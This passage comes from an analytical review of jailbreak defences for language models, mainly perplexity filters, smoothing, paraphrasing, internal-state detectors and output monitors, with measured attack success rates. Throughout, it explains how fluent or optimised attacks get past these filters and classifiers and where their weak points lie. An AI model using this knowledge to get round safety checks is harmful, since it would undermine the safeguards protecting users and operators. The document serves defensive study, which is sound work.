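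Three of his methods use ordinary prose, written by an open language model that never refuses. It either rephrases the request once in a persuasive way, revises its prompt after each refusal, or explores several lines of revision and keeps the promising ones. The fourth method applies fixed transformations without any feedback, such as encodings, ciphers and splitting the request into pieces. The success rates were:

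| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several lines of revision | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated revision | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The gap between the first row and the last is large, but fluency is only one of the differences. Repeated revision also lets the attacker learn from refusals, while a fixed encoding doesn't. The single persuasive rewrite is a fairer comparison with the fixed transformations because neither uses feedback. The rewrite succeeded about 18 times as often on Opus 4.8 and about 12 times as often on Fable 5.

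The single rewrite worked on a larger share of requests than the six transformations did, even allowing for the counting method. Franco tried all six transformations on each request and counted each as a separate attempt, which lowers their success rate. But if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the transformations would still have worked on only 1% of requests, compared with 3% for the single rewrite.

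The last row isn't purely a measure of strange text, because the fixed transformations include role-play and an encyclopedia-style format, which are both readable. Franco also tested no optimised suffixes. These differ from encodings, which have a regular pattern that a model can decode and that developers can include in safety training.

Smaller open models show a different pattern. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Encoded or otherwise disguised requests drew at least partly harmful answers 62% of the time, compared with 53% for requests framed as hypothetical or fictional, but only 7% of the answers to disguised requests were clearly harmful. Niloy and Rahaman call the results provisional because an initial human check found much less harm than the 14-billion-parameter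 model they used as a judge. The study's "perplexity filter" applies a rule about special characters and encodings and computes no probabilities, so its results do not show how well real perplexity filters work.

The two studies suggest that safety training now protects frontier models against common encodings, but that attacks written in prose still work. If so, perplexity filters would be least useful on the models with the best safety training, because most of the attacks that still work on those models are ones the filters miss. However, the studies used very different judges, which could explain much of the difference between their results.

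*ADVERSA* (2026) tested an attacker that wrote in prose against models from three companies, with five conversations per model. The attacker succeeded in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. This shows that readable attacks can still work on models of this generation, but five conversations are too few to rank the models or estimate the attack's success rate on each. Two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

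Automated search still matters on such models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. The company's deployed classifier blocked most of them almost every time but rarely stopped a prefix that a search had optimised against it. Although that classifier is a trained model rather than a perplexity filter, it had the same difficulty with an attacker who could search for inputs it accepts.

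## Which legitimate inputs does a filter mistake for attacks?

A perplexity filter can't distinguish an attacker's nonsense from harmless text that is hard to predict. Chat model users often paste in source code, error logs, web addresses and formulas, or misspell words, and many don't write in English. Researchers have published rejection rates for ordinary instructions, emails and translated requests. There seem to be no published rates for logs, web addresses, mathematics, chemical or genetic notation, encoded data, misspelt text or dialect, and only indirect evidence for code.

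### Ordinary instructions

Jain and colleagues ran their 2023 filters on AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 everyday instructions. Each of five chat models scored the instructions for its own filter. These are the shares that passed:

| Scoring model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
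| MPT | 92.4% | 92.9% |

The windowed filter rejected 2.5% of the instructions with ChatGLM and 16% of the same instructions with Guanaco. Much of the difference probably comes from the thresholds. Each depended on a single AdvBench request, so one unusual request could make one filter far more lenient than another. An operator who applies this method to a new model has to measure the rejection rate again.

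Alon and Kamfonas tried fixed thresholds on a larger and more varied collection, scored with GPT-2. They concluded that false positives are a significant challenge for a plain threshold. They gave no rejection rate for it, but one can estimate the rate from their F2 scores. With TP for attacks caught, FN for attacks missed and FP for false alarms,

F2 = 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP)

Nearly all their machine-made attacks scored above 400. At that threshold, the published F2 implies about 270 false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts, or 1%. A threshold of 1,000 missed about a tenth of the attacks, and the F2 there implies a few dozen false alarms, or roughly 0.2% at most.

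Some kinds of input may have much higher false-alarm rates than these averages. Two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from one collection of written instructions, and only 4% were messages from conversations with GPT-4. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores mainly among single words and short phrases from conversations, particularly those with foreign words, formulas, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. If all 270 false alarms were conversation messages, the filter would have rejected about a quarter of the conversation messages in the test. The real share is presumably lower, but a rate that high would be consistent with the 1% average.

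One-token messages such as "yes", "continue" or "389" have no perplexity, because GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it and the first token has none before it. Alon and Kamfonas list 33 of these messages and note that they make sense only as part of a conversation. A filter must either handle them with a separate rule or score each message together with the conversation so far.

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses context in this way to look for intruders in computer logs. A language model trained on normal logs scores each new entry given the earlier ones, and high perplexity counts as a sign of an attack. In a chat, however, the user writes part of the context, so an attacker would have some influence over the score.

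### Code, data and misspellings

Alon and Kamfonas included 10,000 prompts about Python code in their data, with about 1,500 in the test set. Their classifier, which takes a prompt's length into account, raised only about one false alarm in the whole test, so it accepted nearly all the code prompts. But it had trained on 7,000 others from the same collection. The result is weak evidence of how it would handle other programming languages, or the broken code fragments that people paste in when they need help.

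Boreiko and colleagues don't report a separate rate for code. Their pair counts come from a corpus that includes a lot of source code, so their filter may accept common code more readily than one based on GPT-2, which was trained mostly on web pages. Names that programmers make up could still produce pairs that aren't in the corpus.

Other data is unpredictable by nature. Suppose a string consists of random characters from an alphabet of k characters, and each token covers c of them on average. Even a perfect model could then do no better on average than a perplexity of about kᶜ:

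| Kind of data | Size of alphabet | One character per token | Two characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequences | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Hexadecimal codes, common in logs | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| Base64, which turns files into keyboard characters | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |

A compressed or encrypted file in Base64 is close to random. At two characters per token, its perplexity would exceed both the threshold of 1,000 and NVIDIA's 1,845.65, whichever model scored it, but at one character per token it could pass. A genetic sequence may look just as strange to a person, but a model that recognises it has to predict among only four letters. A table of pairs can't use context to recognise the sequence, so it might score it much higher. These comparisons rest on lower limits on perplexity for idealised data, so they don't replace a measured rejection rate.

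Web addresses and chemical names often combine familiar pieces with characters that are hard to predict. Shi and colleagues name code, web addresses and mathematics as likely sources of false alarms. But they set their threshold on emails, so their reported false alarm rate of 1% or less doesn't cover these inputs.

The only evidence on misspellings is the film example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Its score of 1,045 is just above the best fixed threshold Alon and Kamfonas found, though in a longer prompt the other words would dilute the effect of misspellings on the score.

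The bigram filter tolerates an isolated typing error too. But a misspelt word usually breaks into fragments that add one or two rare pairs, and three rare pairs in one window can trigger a rejection, so two misspellings close together might be enough. People who have dyslexia, or who spell a dialect as they speak it, may write several nonstandard spellings in one sentence. A filter probably rejects their messages more often than those of people who only occasionally mistype a word.

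### Other languages

Boreiko and colleagues measured the effect of language directly. They translated HarmBench requests and counted how many the bigram filter rejected, at the threshold that passes 99.9% of natural text:

| Language | Requests rejected |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| English | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 0% |
| Korean | 0% |

The filter rejected one of 300 requests in English, but between 17% and 69% of requests in the eight other languages that use the Latin alphabet. In four languages with other scripts, it rejected at most 1%. Zero rejections in 300 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

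These percentages isolate the effect of language, because the HarmBench requests had the same content in every language. They are not false-alarm rates for ordinary traffic, because the requests are harmful. However, the English rate is close to the 0.1% that the filter rejects among harmless English instructions, which suggests that the harmful content made little difference. The filter would therefore probably reject harmless Finnish questions of similar length about as often as the Finnish HarmBench requests, though text written by a Finnish speaker may score differently from a translation.

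The rates are high because the pair counts come from a mostly English corpus. Llama 2's tokenizer cuts a Finnish word into short fragments, many of which also occur in English words. The fragments are common, but English text rarely puts them in the order Finnish does, and the filter penalizes unseen combinations of common tokens most heavily.

The zeros for Chinese and Korean may come from the tokenizer, although this is an inference that Boreiko and colleagues didn't test. Llama 2's vocabulary lacks many Chinese and most Korean characters. The tokenizer represents a missing character by three bytes, each of which is a token. For Korean syllables, the first byte has only 4 possible values and the other two have 64 each. If the pair counts reflected just these possibilities, even random Korean syllables would have a perplexity of about

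(4 × 64 × 64)^(1/3) ≈ 25

which is far below the limit of 38,276. Characters that do have their own token could pass for a different reason. If such a token hardly ever occurs in the corpus, smoothing gives whatever follows it a probability of about 1 in 32,000. A window of such pairs would score about 32,000, still just under the limit.

If this is right, the filter doesn't distinguish good Korean from nonsense in the same script and would let both through. Running random strings of Korean characters through it would test this. The rates might change with a newer tokenizer that has more Chinese and Korean tokens.

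No comparable figures exist for neural filters, which should do better on languages that are common in the scoring model's training data. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested a filter on prompts in Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but that filter compares meanings instead of using perplexity.

### When attacks are rare

Most users are not attackers, so even a filter with a low rejection rate can raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks. If a service receives a million honest prompts and 100 attacks, a filter that rejects 0.1% of honest prompts raises about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches every attack, only about 9% of its 1,100 flags are correct. This is the best case, because the filter will miss fluent attacks. The perplexity detector in *Breaking the Assumptions* caught none, and if all 100 attacks were of that kind, every flag would be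 a false alarm.

A small group of users can account for most of a filter's false alarms. If 5% of a million honest prompts were in German (an invented share) and the filter rejected 29% of those, it would raise 14,500 false alarms on German prompts and 950 on all the others. At most 0.6% of its flags would then be attacks. German speakers would find the filter close to unusable, even though English speakers might hardly notice it.

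Tests of detectors usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each model, and compares how well detectors locate the start of a suffix at a false-positive rate of about 10%. If a detector caught every attack at that rate, about 91% of its flags would be correct. On the imagined service, it would raise 100,000 false alarms, and only 0.1% of its flags would be correct. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* focuses on false-positive rates of 1% or less, on the grounds that deployed systems need strict limits. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms on the imagined service.

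### Long documents

Rejection rates measured on short prompts don't carry over to long ones, because a windowed filter rejects the whole input if any one window fails. A 1,000-token document contains 993 overlapping windows of eight tokens. If each window failed independently with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of rejection would be

1 − 0.999⁹⁹³ ≈ 63%

The windows are not independent, though. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so one strange phrase can make several fail at once. Odd text is also concentrated in certain prompts. In Boreiko and colleagues' data, 99.9% of windows passed, and so did 99.9% of whole Alpaca prompts, which average 30 tokens. A prompt of that length has 23 windows, so if failures were independent, the filter would have rejected about 2.3% of prompts instead of the observed 0.1%.

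If we treat the 1,000-token document as 33 Alpaca prompts in a row, each with a 0.1% chance of rejection, the estimated chance that the filter rejects it falls to about 3%. For a document of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 96%. That figure may also be too high, because some documents are plain prose throughout. But many long documents contain a table, a list of references or a few web addresses, and one of these could be enough for the filter to reject the whole document.

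Scoring the whole document at once avoids this problem, but brings back the dilution that windows are meant to prevent. Perplexity also varies widely among clean documents. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to score 495 clean passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search questions with answers from Wikipedia. Their mean perplexity was 29.0, with a standard deviation of 101.1. At least one passage must have scored far above the rest, and a single passage at about 2,300 would be enough to produce that spread. Clean passages from another collection, HotpotQA, had a mean of only 13.3, so a threshold that suits one source may not suit another.

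### Separate thresholds for each language or subject

An operator could set a different threshold for each kind of text, so that Finnish questions, chemistry and English prose each pass 99.9% of the time. Existing software allows this. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.server* lists the thresholds of its two perplexity rules as optional values in each request, with fixed defaults if the application sends none. Red Hat describes a server that holds one guardrail configuration per department. Each department names its configuration in its requests, so a genetics laboratory and a help desk could have different limits.

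Setting the thresholds takes a lot of data. If a threshold is meant to pass 99.9% of harmless prompts, only about one in a sample of 1,000 should exceed it, so one unusual prompt could decide where the threshold goes. A reliable estimate needs many thousands of prompts for each language and subject, and these prompts will be hardest to collect for the languages that the filter handles worst.

Raising the threshold enough to admit Finnish would probably also admit a good deal of nonsense. The two look alike under pair counts from English text, since both put common fragments in an unfamiliar order. It would be better to count pairs in Finnish text or use a model trained on Finnish, much as *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* trains its model on normal logs.

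The filter then has to select a setting, and attackers will look for the most lenient one. If users can choose a configuration by sending its name, an attacker can name the one with the highest threshold. If the software selects a setting based on the prompt's language, an attacker can switch or mix languages. Tying each setting to an account stops users from choosing by name, but the operator of a public chatbot knows little about its users.

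### Exempting code

Exempting code from the filter would spare programmers many rejections, but code is also where attackers could most easily hide a suffix. For most of the models they attacked, the suffixes that Boreiko and colleagues adapted to the bigram filter contained many pairs typical of source code. Those suffixes still had to stay below the perplexity limit, which an exemption would remove.

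The risk depends on what is exempt. If any prompt containing code skips the filter, an attacker only has to include a few lines of a program. If only the code is exempt, the software has to separate it from the rest of the prompt, and may misclassify a suffix full of brackets and backslashes as code. Accepting only code that follows the rules of its language would exclude most suffixes, but also many honest users, who often ask for help because their code doesn't run. Error messages would fail the check too, since they aren't code.

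A safer approach is to score code with a model trained on code, using a separate threshold. Such a model can predict well-formed code fairly well, but not a jumble of code fragments. A table of pairs is less suitable because a suffix can make no sense as a program even when each of its pairs is common in code. The new threshold would also need testing against adaptive attacks.

### Checking flagged prompts again

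A false alarm inconveniences the user much less if it leads to another check instead of a rejection. In the example with a million honest prompts, a slower, more accurate detector would have to examine about 1,100 flagged prompts at most. Jain and colleagues' windowed filters rejected 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, so with them the detector would have to examine about 89,000. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* studies this trade-off with Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and counts how often the model has to run.

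NVIDIA's trained jailbreak detector could serve as the second check. NVIDIA reports that it wrongly flags 0.42% of harmless prompts and misses 4.35% of jailbreaks. Used alone on every prompt, it would raise about 4,200 false alarms. Used after the perplexity filter, it would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about four and keep about 96 of the 100 attacks, assuming that the filter had flagged all 100 and that the two detectors' errors were unrelated. The errors are probably related, however, since both detectors could misclassify a prompt in Finnish or a page of log entries. NVIDIA's miss rate also comes from a public collection of jailbreaks and may not hold for nonsense suffixes.

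Some second checks raise more false alarms than the filter. Shi and colleagues also tried a classifier built on ShieldGemma, a Google model for detecting unsafe content. It flagged 31% of harmless emails in tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% in tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They think this happened because the harmless emails were spam, which resembles some of the content ShieldGemma had learned to flag. Asking a model directly whether the input contained an injected instruction produced false alarms in 2% of cases with Pro and none with Flash.

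*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) splits a prompt into segments, labels each one with a classifier, and then applies a simpler second check, a rule that clears flagged segments unlikely to be real suffixes. The rule lowered the false-positive rate. However, the classifier's harmless training segments all came from Alpaca instructions, so the result may not extend to code or logs.

Jain and colleagues also suggest using flags to help identify malicious users. This could work where false alarms are rare and random. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest user who sends 1,000 prompts would be flagged about once, whereas someone searching for a suffix through the service might submit thousands of strange strings. But a person who writes in Hungarian would have about six in ten messages flagged if the rate from the translation test applied. Unless the operator first corrects for language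 and subject, counting flags will single out such users along with the attackers.

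## Which defences do not depend on natural-looking text?

Other defences change the prompt before the model reads it, work on the model's internal state, or check the answer, none of which requires judging how natural the prompt looks.

### Rewording the prompt

A defence can alter every prompt slightly. Optimised suffixes are often brittle, so this may stop them from working, and it should not change the meaning of an ordinary request.

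Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. The paraphrase usually keeps the request but drops the suffix, because the suffix is a string of fragments with no meaning to restate. GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without a suffix. Alpaca, a third open chat model, complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, and paraphrasing only lowered GCG's success from 96% to 88%. Paraphrasing can therefore stop a suffix from working, but the target model still has to refuse the request that remains. GPT-3.5 also gave some extra protection by refusing to paraphrase some of the harmful requests.

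The models' scores on everyday instructions fell by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspect that some of the drop came from GPT-3.5 occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it.

An attacker who knows the paraphraser's parameters can attack it too. Jain and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as a paraphraser and ran GCG to find an input that made it return a chosen adversarial string. The model returned all ten tokens of the string. This is a single demonstration, and the attack would be harder if the parameters were secret, but it shows that paraphrasing doesn't reliably destroy a suffix.

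### Splitting words into different tokens

A milder approach leaves the text unchanged and alters only how the tokenizer splits it. If the tokenizer skips a random share of its usual merges, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". Models can usually still read the text, because they have seen misspellings and unusual words split in the same way. But a jailbreak suffix may depend on one exact sequence of tokens, which the new split can disrupt.

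Jain and colleagues got the best results on Vicuna and Guanaco when the tokenizer skipped 40% of merges. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models answered:

| Model | GCG, normal tokens | GCG, split tokens | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, split tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

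Splitting tokens is a much weaker defence than paraphrasing. On Vicuna, it also nearly doubled compliance with plain harmful requests, though from a low level. Jain and colleagues suggest that models are worse at refusing when the usual tokenization is disrupted, which fits the idea that safety training covers only familiar forms of a request. They propose splitting tokens during training as well, so that models learn to refuse in either case.

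The defence lowered Vicuna's win rate on everyday instructions from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%. It also makes every prompt longer in tokens. For an adaptive test, the team built suffixes from single characters separated by spaces, which the tokenizer can't split further. With the defence on, these suffixes succeeded on 11% of requests to Vicuna, 50% to Guanaco and 81% to Falcon, and were not clearly more successful than ordinary suffixes. But the team optimised them without the random splitting, and a search that included it might do better.

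### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced a defence that makes several copies of a prompt and changes a randomly chosen share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. The defence then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict. Inserting extra characters equal to 10% of a GCG suffix's length, or overwriting a continuous tenth of the suffix, cut the attack's success rate below 1%.

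Changing a few characters can affect many tokens. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens of four characters each, all tuned by the search to work together. Changing 8 of the 80 characters at random alters about 7 tokens on average.

The vote makes the result more reliable. If each of N copies has an independent chance p of producing a safe answer, and a tie counts as safe, then

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to N

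where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N (an even number here). With ten copies and p = 0.8, the result is safe 99.4% of the time. But with p = 0.2 it is safe only 3.3% of the time. If changing characters doesn't disrupt an attack, the vote can make a prompt that works 80% of the time work about 97% of the time.

*SmoothLLM* also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that it requires the suffix to be "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails with every suffix that differs from it in at least k characters. Taken literally, this assumption is false if another suffix of the same length works and differs in at least k characters, and GCG regularly finds several working suffixes for one request. The paper therefore proposes a probabilistic version of the guarantee.

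### The damage to code and exact notation

Changing characters at random is particularly harmful to text where every character matters. If the defence changes 10% of characters, a 20-character expression survives intact in only about 12% of copies. The vote doesn't fix this, because it only determines whether to refuse, and the answer comes from a single altered copy. So a user who asks about a formula would usually get an answer about a slightly different one.

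Paraphrasing carries a similar risk. A paraphraser may rename a variable or correct the mistake the user was asking about. The GPT-3.5 experiment also limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, which is too short for most programs. Splitting tokens should do the least damage because it keeps every character in place. These are predictions, since Jain and colleagues measured the loss of performance only on general instructions.

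*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also argues that character changes reduce ordinary performance too much for the robustness they add. Its method makes copies of the prompt by paraphrasing, summarising or translating it, then takes a vote among the responses. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most defences of this family need a second model, which adds computation and may itself need defending. Its own method adds random noise to the tokens' embeddings, which avoids both the second model and the misspelt text.

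### The same defences against fluent attacks

All these changes work by breaking something fragile, and a persuasive story survives a few typing errors. *Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit of defences on open models, tested four such defences on its readable jailbreaks. Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 account for most of the successes:

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
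|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| *SmoothLLM* | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Reworded copies and a vote | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Hidden words restored by the model, and a vote | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |

None of these defences gave consistent protection. The audit emphasises that the jailbreak success rate on Phi-4 rose under *SmoothLLM*, and suggests that the noise disturbs surface features of the text that the model had learned to refuse. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the rise has a p-value of about 0.03 and is the largest of 30 comparisons, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Erase-and-Check only screens prompts and shouldn't be able to cause a jailbreak, yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% under it. Chance or errors by the judge can evidently move these figures by about as much as *SmoothLLM* did.

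Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the attacker added a suffix of at most d tokens and the defence deletes up to d, one version is the plain harmful request. The defence therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches plain harmful requests. This holds for any suffix of that length, fluent or not, including one designed to beat the defence. According to the audit, the method's inventors certified accuracies of 92% and 99% with two different filters.

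The drawback is that a harmless prompt must pass every check too. With d = 20 there are 21 checks, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the defence would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors overlap, so the rate should be lower. But shortening a prompt can also create a false alarm. For example, programmers ask how to "kill a child process", which looks like a request for help with murder when the last word is removed.

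The guarantee also covers only attacks with a suffix that can be erased. In the audit, the average success rate was the same whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because a role-play scenario has no such suffix.

### Turning down the suffix's influence

A GCG suffix works largely by dominating what the final template tokens take in before the reply begins. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* used this to build a defence that needs no training and doesn't have to locate the suffix. It ranks all the connections from the user's text to those template tokens by their attention scores and reduces the top 1% to a tenth of their strength. On 1,500 GCG prompts per model, this had the following effect:

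| Model | GCG success | Instruction score (AlpacaEval) | Knowledge score (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The starting rates are presumably equal because the researchers chose the prompts that way, so they don't show how vulnerable each model is. The defence reduces ordinary performance much less than paraphrasing does. It should also harm code less, though nobody has checked this. It weakens only what reaches the template tokens, so the model can still use the exact text of the prompt when writing its reply.

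The researchers tested suffixes made for the undefended models. An attacker with the model's parameters could run GCG with the suppression switched on and might find a suffix that spreads its influence over more than 1% of the connections. The defence is probably also less effective against readable jailbreaks, since the handwritten ones in the study had much lower dominance than GCG suffixes.

### Reading signs of harm inside the model

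An attack can prevent a refusal without removing every sign that the request is harmful. Yin and colleagues looked for such signs in individual attention heads. They collected pairs in which a model refused a plain request but answered the same request when an attack was added. Only about 2% to 3% of roughly 10,000 attack samples qualified, leaving 176 pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

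The attacks suppressed one group of heads, mostly in the early layers, and made another group in the middle layers respond more strongly. The researchers then imitated an attack by pushing eight of the early heads away from refusal. Llama 3 went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to answering 95% of them, while doing the same to 21 random heads got it to answer only 4%.

Their detector finds places in the network where harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different activations, combines the strongest signals, and flags prompts above a threshold. It needs no training and takes only one pass through the model. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages accuracy on harmful and harmless inputs, with a maximum of 1. Across ten test sets it scored 0.888 on Llama 3, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a trained guard model. On Llama 2 it scored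 0.752, and on one set of adversarial prompts it did worse than that model's own refusals (0.797 against 0.832).

The test sets were half harmful and half harmless, so these scores are a poor guide to the number of false alarms in ordinary traffic. The attacks were also existing ones, whose makers had no reason to remove the signals that the detector reads. Someone with the model's parameters could change the search objective to find a suffix that also suppresses those signals. This would be harder with a closed model, because attackers can't see its activations.

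Another approach asks whether a conversation is unfamiliar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including jailbreaks. They then added a detector that measures how far a conversation's internal state x lies from those of safe training conversations:

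D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average state of the safe conversations and Σ describes how their states vary. A difference counts for more in directions where safe conversations vary little. For example, if the state were a single number with a standard deviation of 2, a conversation 6 away from the average would have a distance of 3.

The team set each threshold so that 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data would trigger it. On its own, a guard model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 46.3% of the jailbreaks. Adding the distance detector raised this to 64.7%. But the combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, none of which the guard model had flagged on its own.

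Like a fluency filter, this detector flags harmless text that is unfamiliar, but the error is easier to correct. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data, it flagged 7.6% of the other harmless Swahili conversations, and its average detection rate across the seven kinds of failure stayed the same. Developers would presumably need to do this for every language and notation their users write in, and they have to know which ones are missing from the data.

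### Checking the answer

A defence that checks only the model's answer doesn't have to interpret the suffix. However the attacker varies the prompt, the attack succeeds only if the answer contains usable harmful content, and that content looks much the same whether the prompt was a jumble of fragments, a poem or a plain question.

In practice, a judge often needs to see the prompt as well, because a reply like "Use twice as much of the second one" could be about a cake recipe or something dangerous. But the suffix can then influence the judge too. This may be one reason why the guard model in Feng and colleagues' study, which read both sides of each conversation, caught fewer than half of the jailbreaks, compared with 90.8% of unsafe conversations similar to its training data.

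Attackers can also try to fool the judge through the model's answer. They might ask for a reply in code or in another language, or make the model add a string that misleads the judge. The paraphraser experiment showed that an optimised prompt can make a model output ten chosen nonsense tokens, so this last attack is at least conceivable. But each extra demand makes it harder to find a working prompt, because the same prompt has to produce both the harmful content and the disguise.

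Checking answers requires an extra model run, and the operator has to delay the reply or be ready to cut it off partway. If the judge sees only the reply, it won't flag a harmless prompt for containing code or misspellings. False alarms would instead affect users who want legitimate answers about dangerous subjects, such as medical staff who ask about poisons.

Feng and colleagues describe monitoring as the most promising defence against jailbreaks today, after years of attempts to make the models themselves resistant. Their example is Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained to block unsafe responses. Search can also find inputs that get past trained classifiers. For example, an optimised prefix usually got past Anthropic's deployed classifier.

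### Perplexity as one signal among several

Perplexity is more useful as part of a score than as a reason to reject a prompt. Feng and colleagues combined it with their guard model by a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce detection of unsafe conversations already familiar to the guard model. They computed perplexity with a language model they had fine-tuned on safe conversations, so it reflects both how natural a conversation is and how much it differs from those safe conversations.

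Adding perplexity raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46.3% to 61.1%, and adding the distance detector raised it further to 70.0%. Perplexity alone wrongly flagged 10.9% of harmless Swahili, while the two detectors together wrongly flagged 97.8%. With another family of models, the best combination on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well on average as a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. But perplexity didn't help catch models that hid their use of tools, because a few odd tokens barely change the average over a long conversation.

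The jailbreaks came from existing collections, so these figures don't show how well the combination resists an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could lower the perplexity by writing fluent text, but would still have to get past the guard model.

Defenders can also use perplexity to choose which prompts get a treatment that takes more compute or does more damage. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a filter flags. Their windowed filters flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, so if paraphrasing lowers quality by 10%, this would reduce the average loss to about 1%. But the loss would fall hardest on legitimate users who submit code and formulas, which filters are most likely to flag and paraphrasing handles worst. Checking the answers to flagged prompts instead would avoid this, since it leaves the prompts unchanged.

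*GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests a layered defence against an adaptive attack. The first layer compares each prompt with known jailbreaks, and a second component then examines the prompt. The attack started from 1,440 jailbreak prompts and replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the known ones. This got 232 prompts (16.1%) past the first layer, but only 48 of them passed the second and 20 (1.4%) obtained a harmful answer. The original prompts succeeded more often, at 4.9%.

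The paper suggests that the synonyms removed some of what made the prompts work. If so, an attacker who adapts to one layer may do worse against the next. But the search stopped as soon as a prompt passed the first layer, and it did not reward prompts for passing the second or obtaining an answer. A search like PRS or GCG against all the layers at once would be a much harder test.
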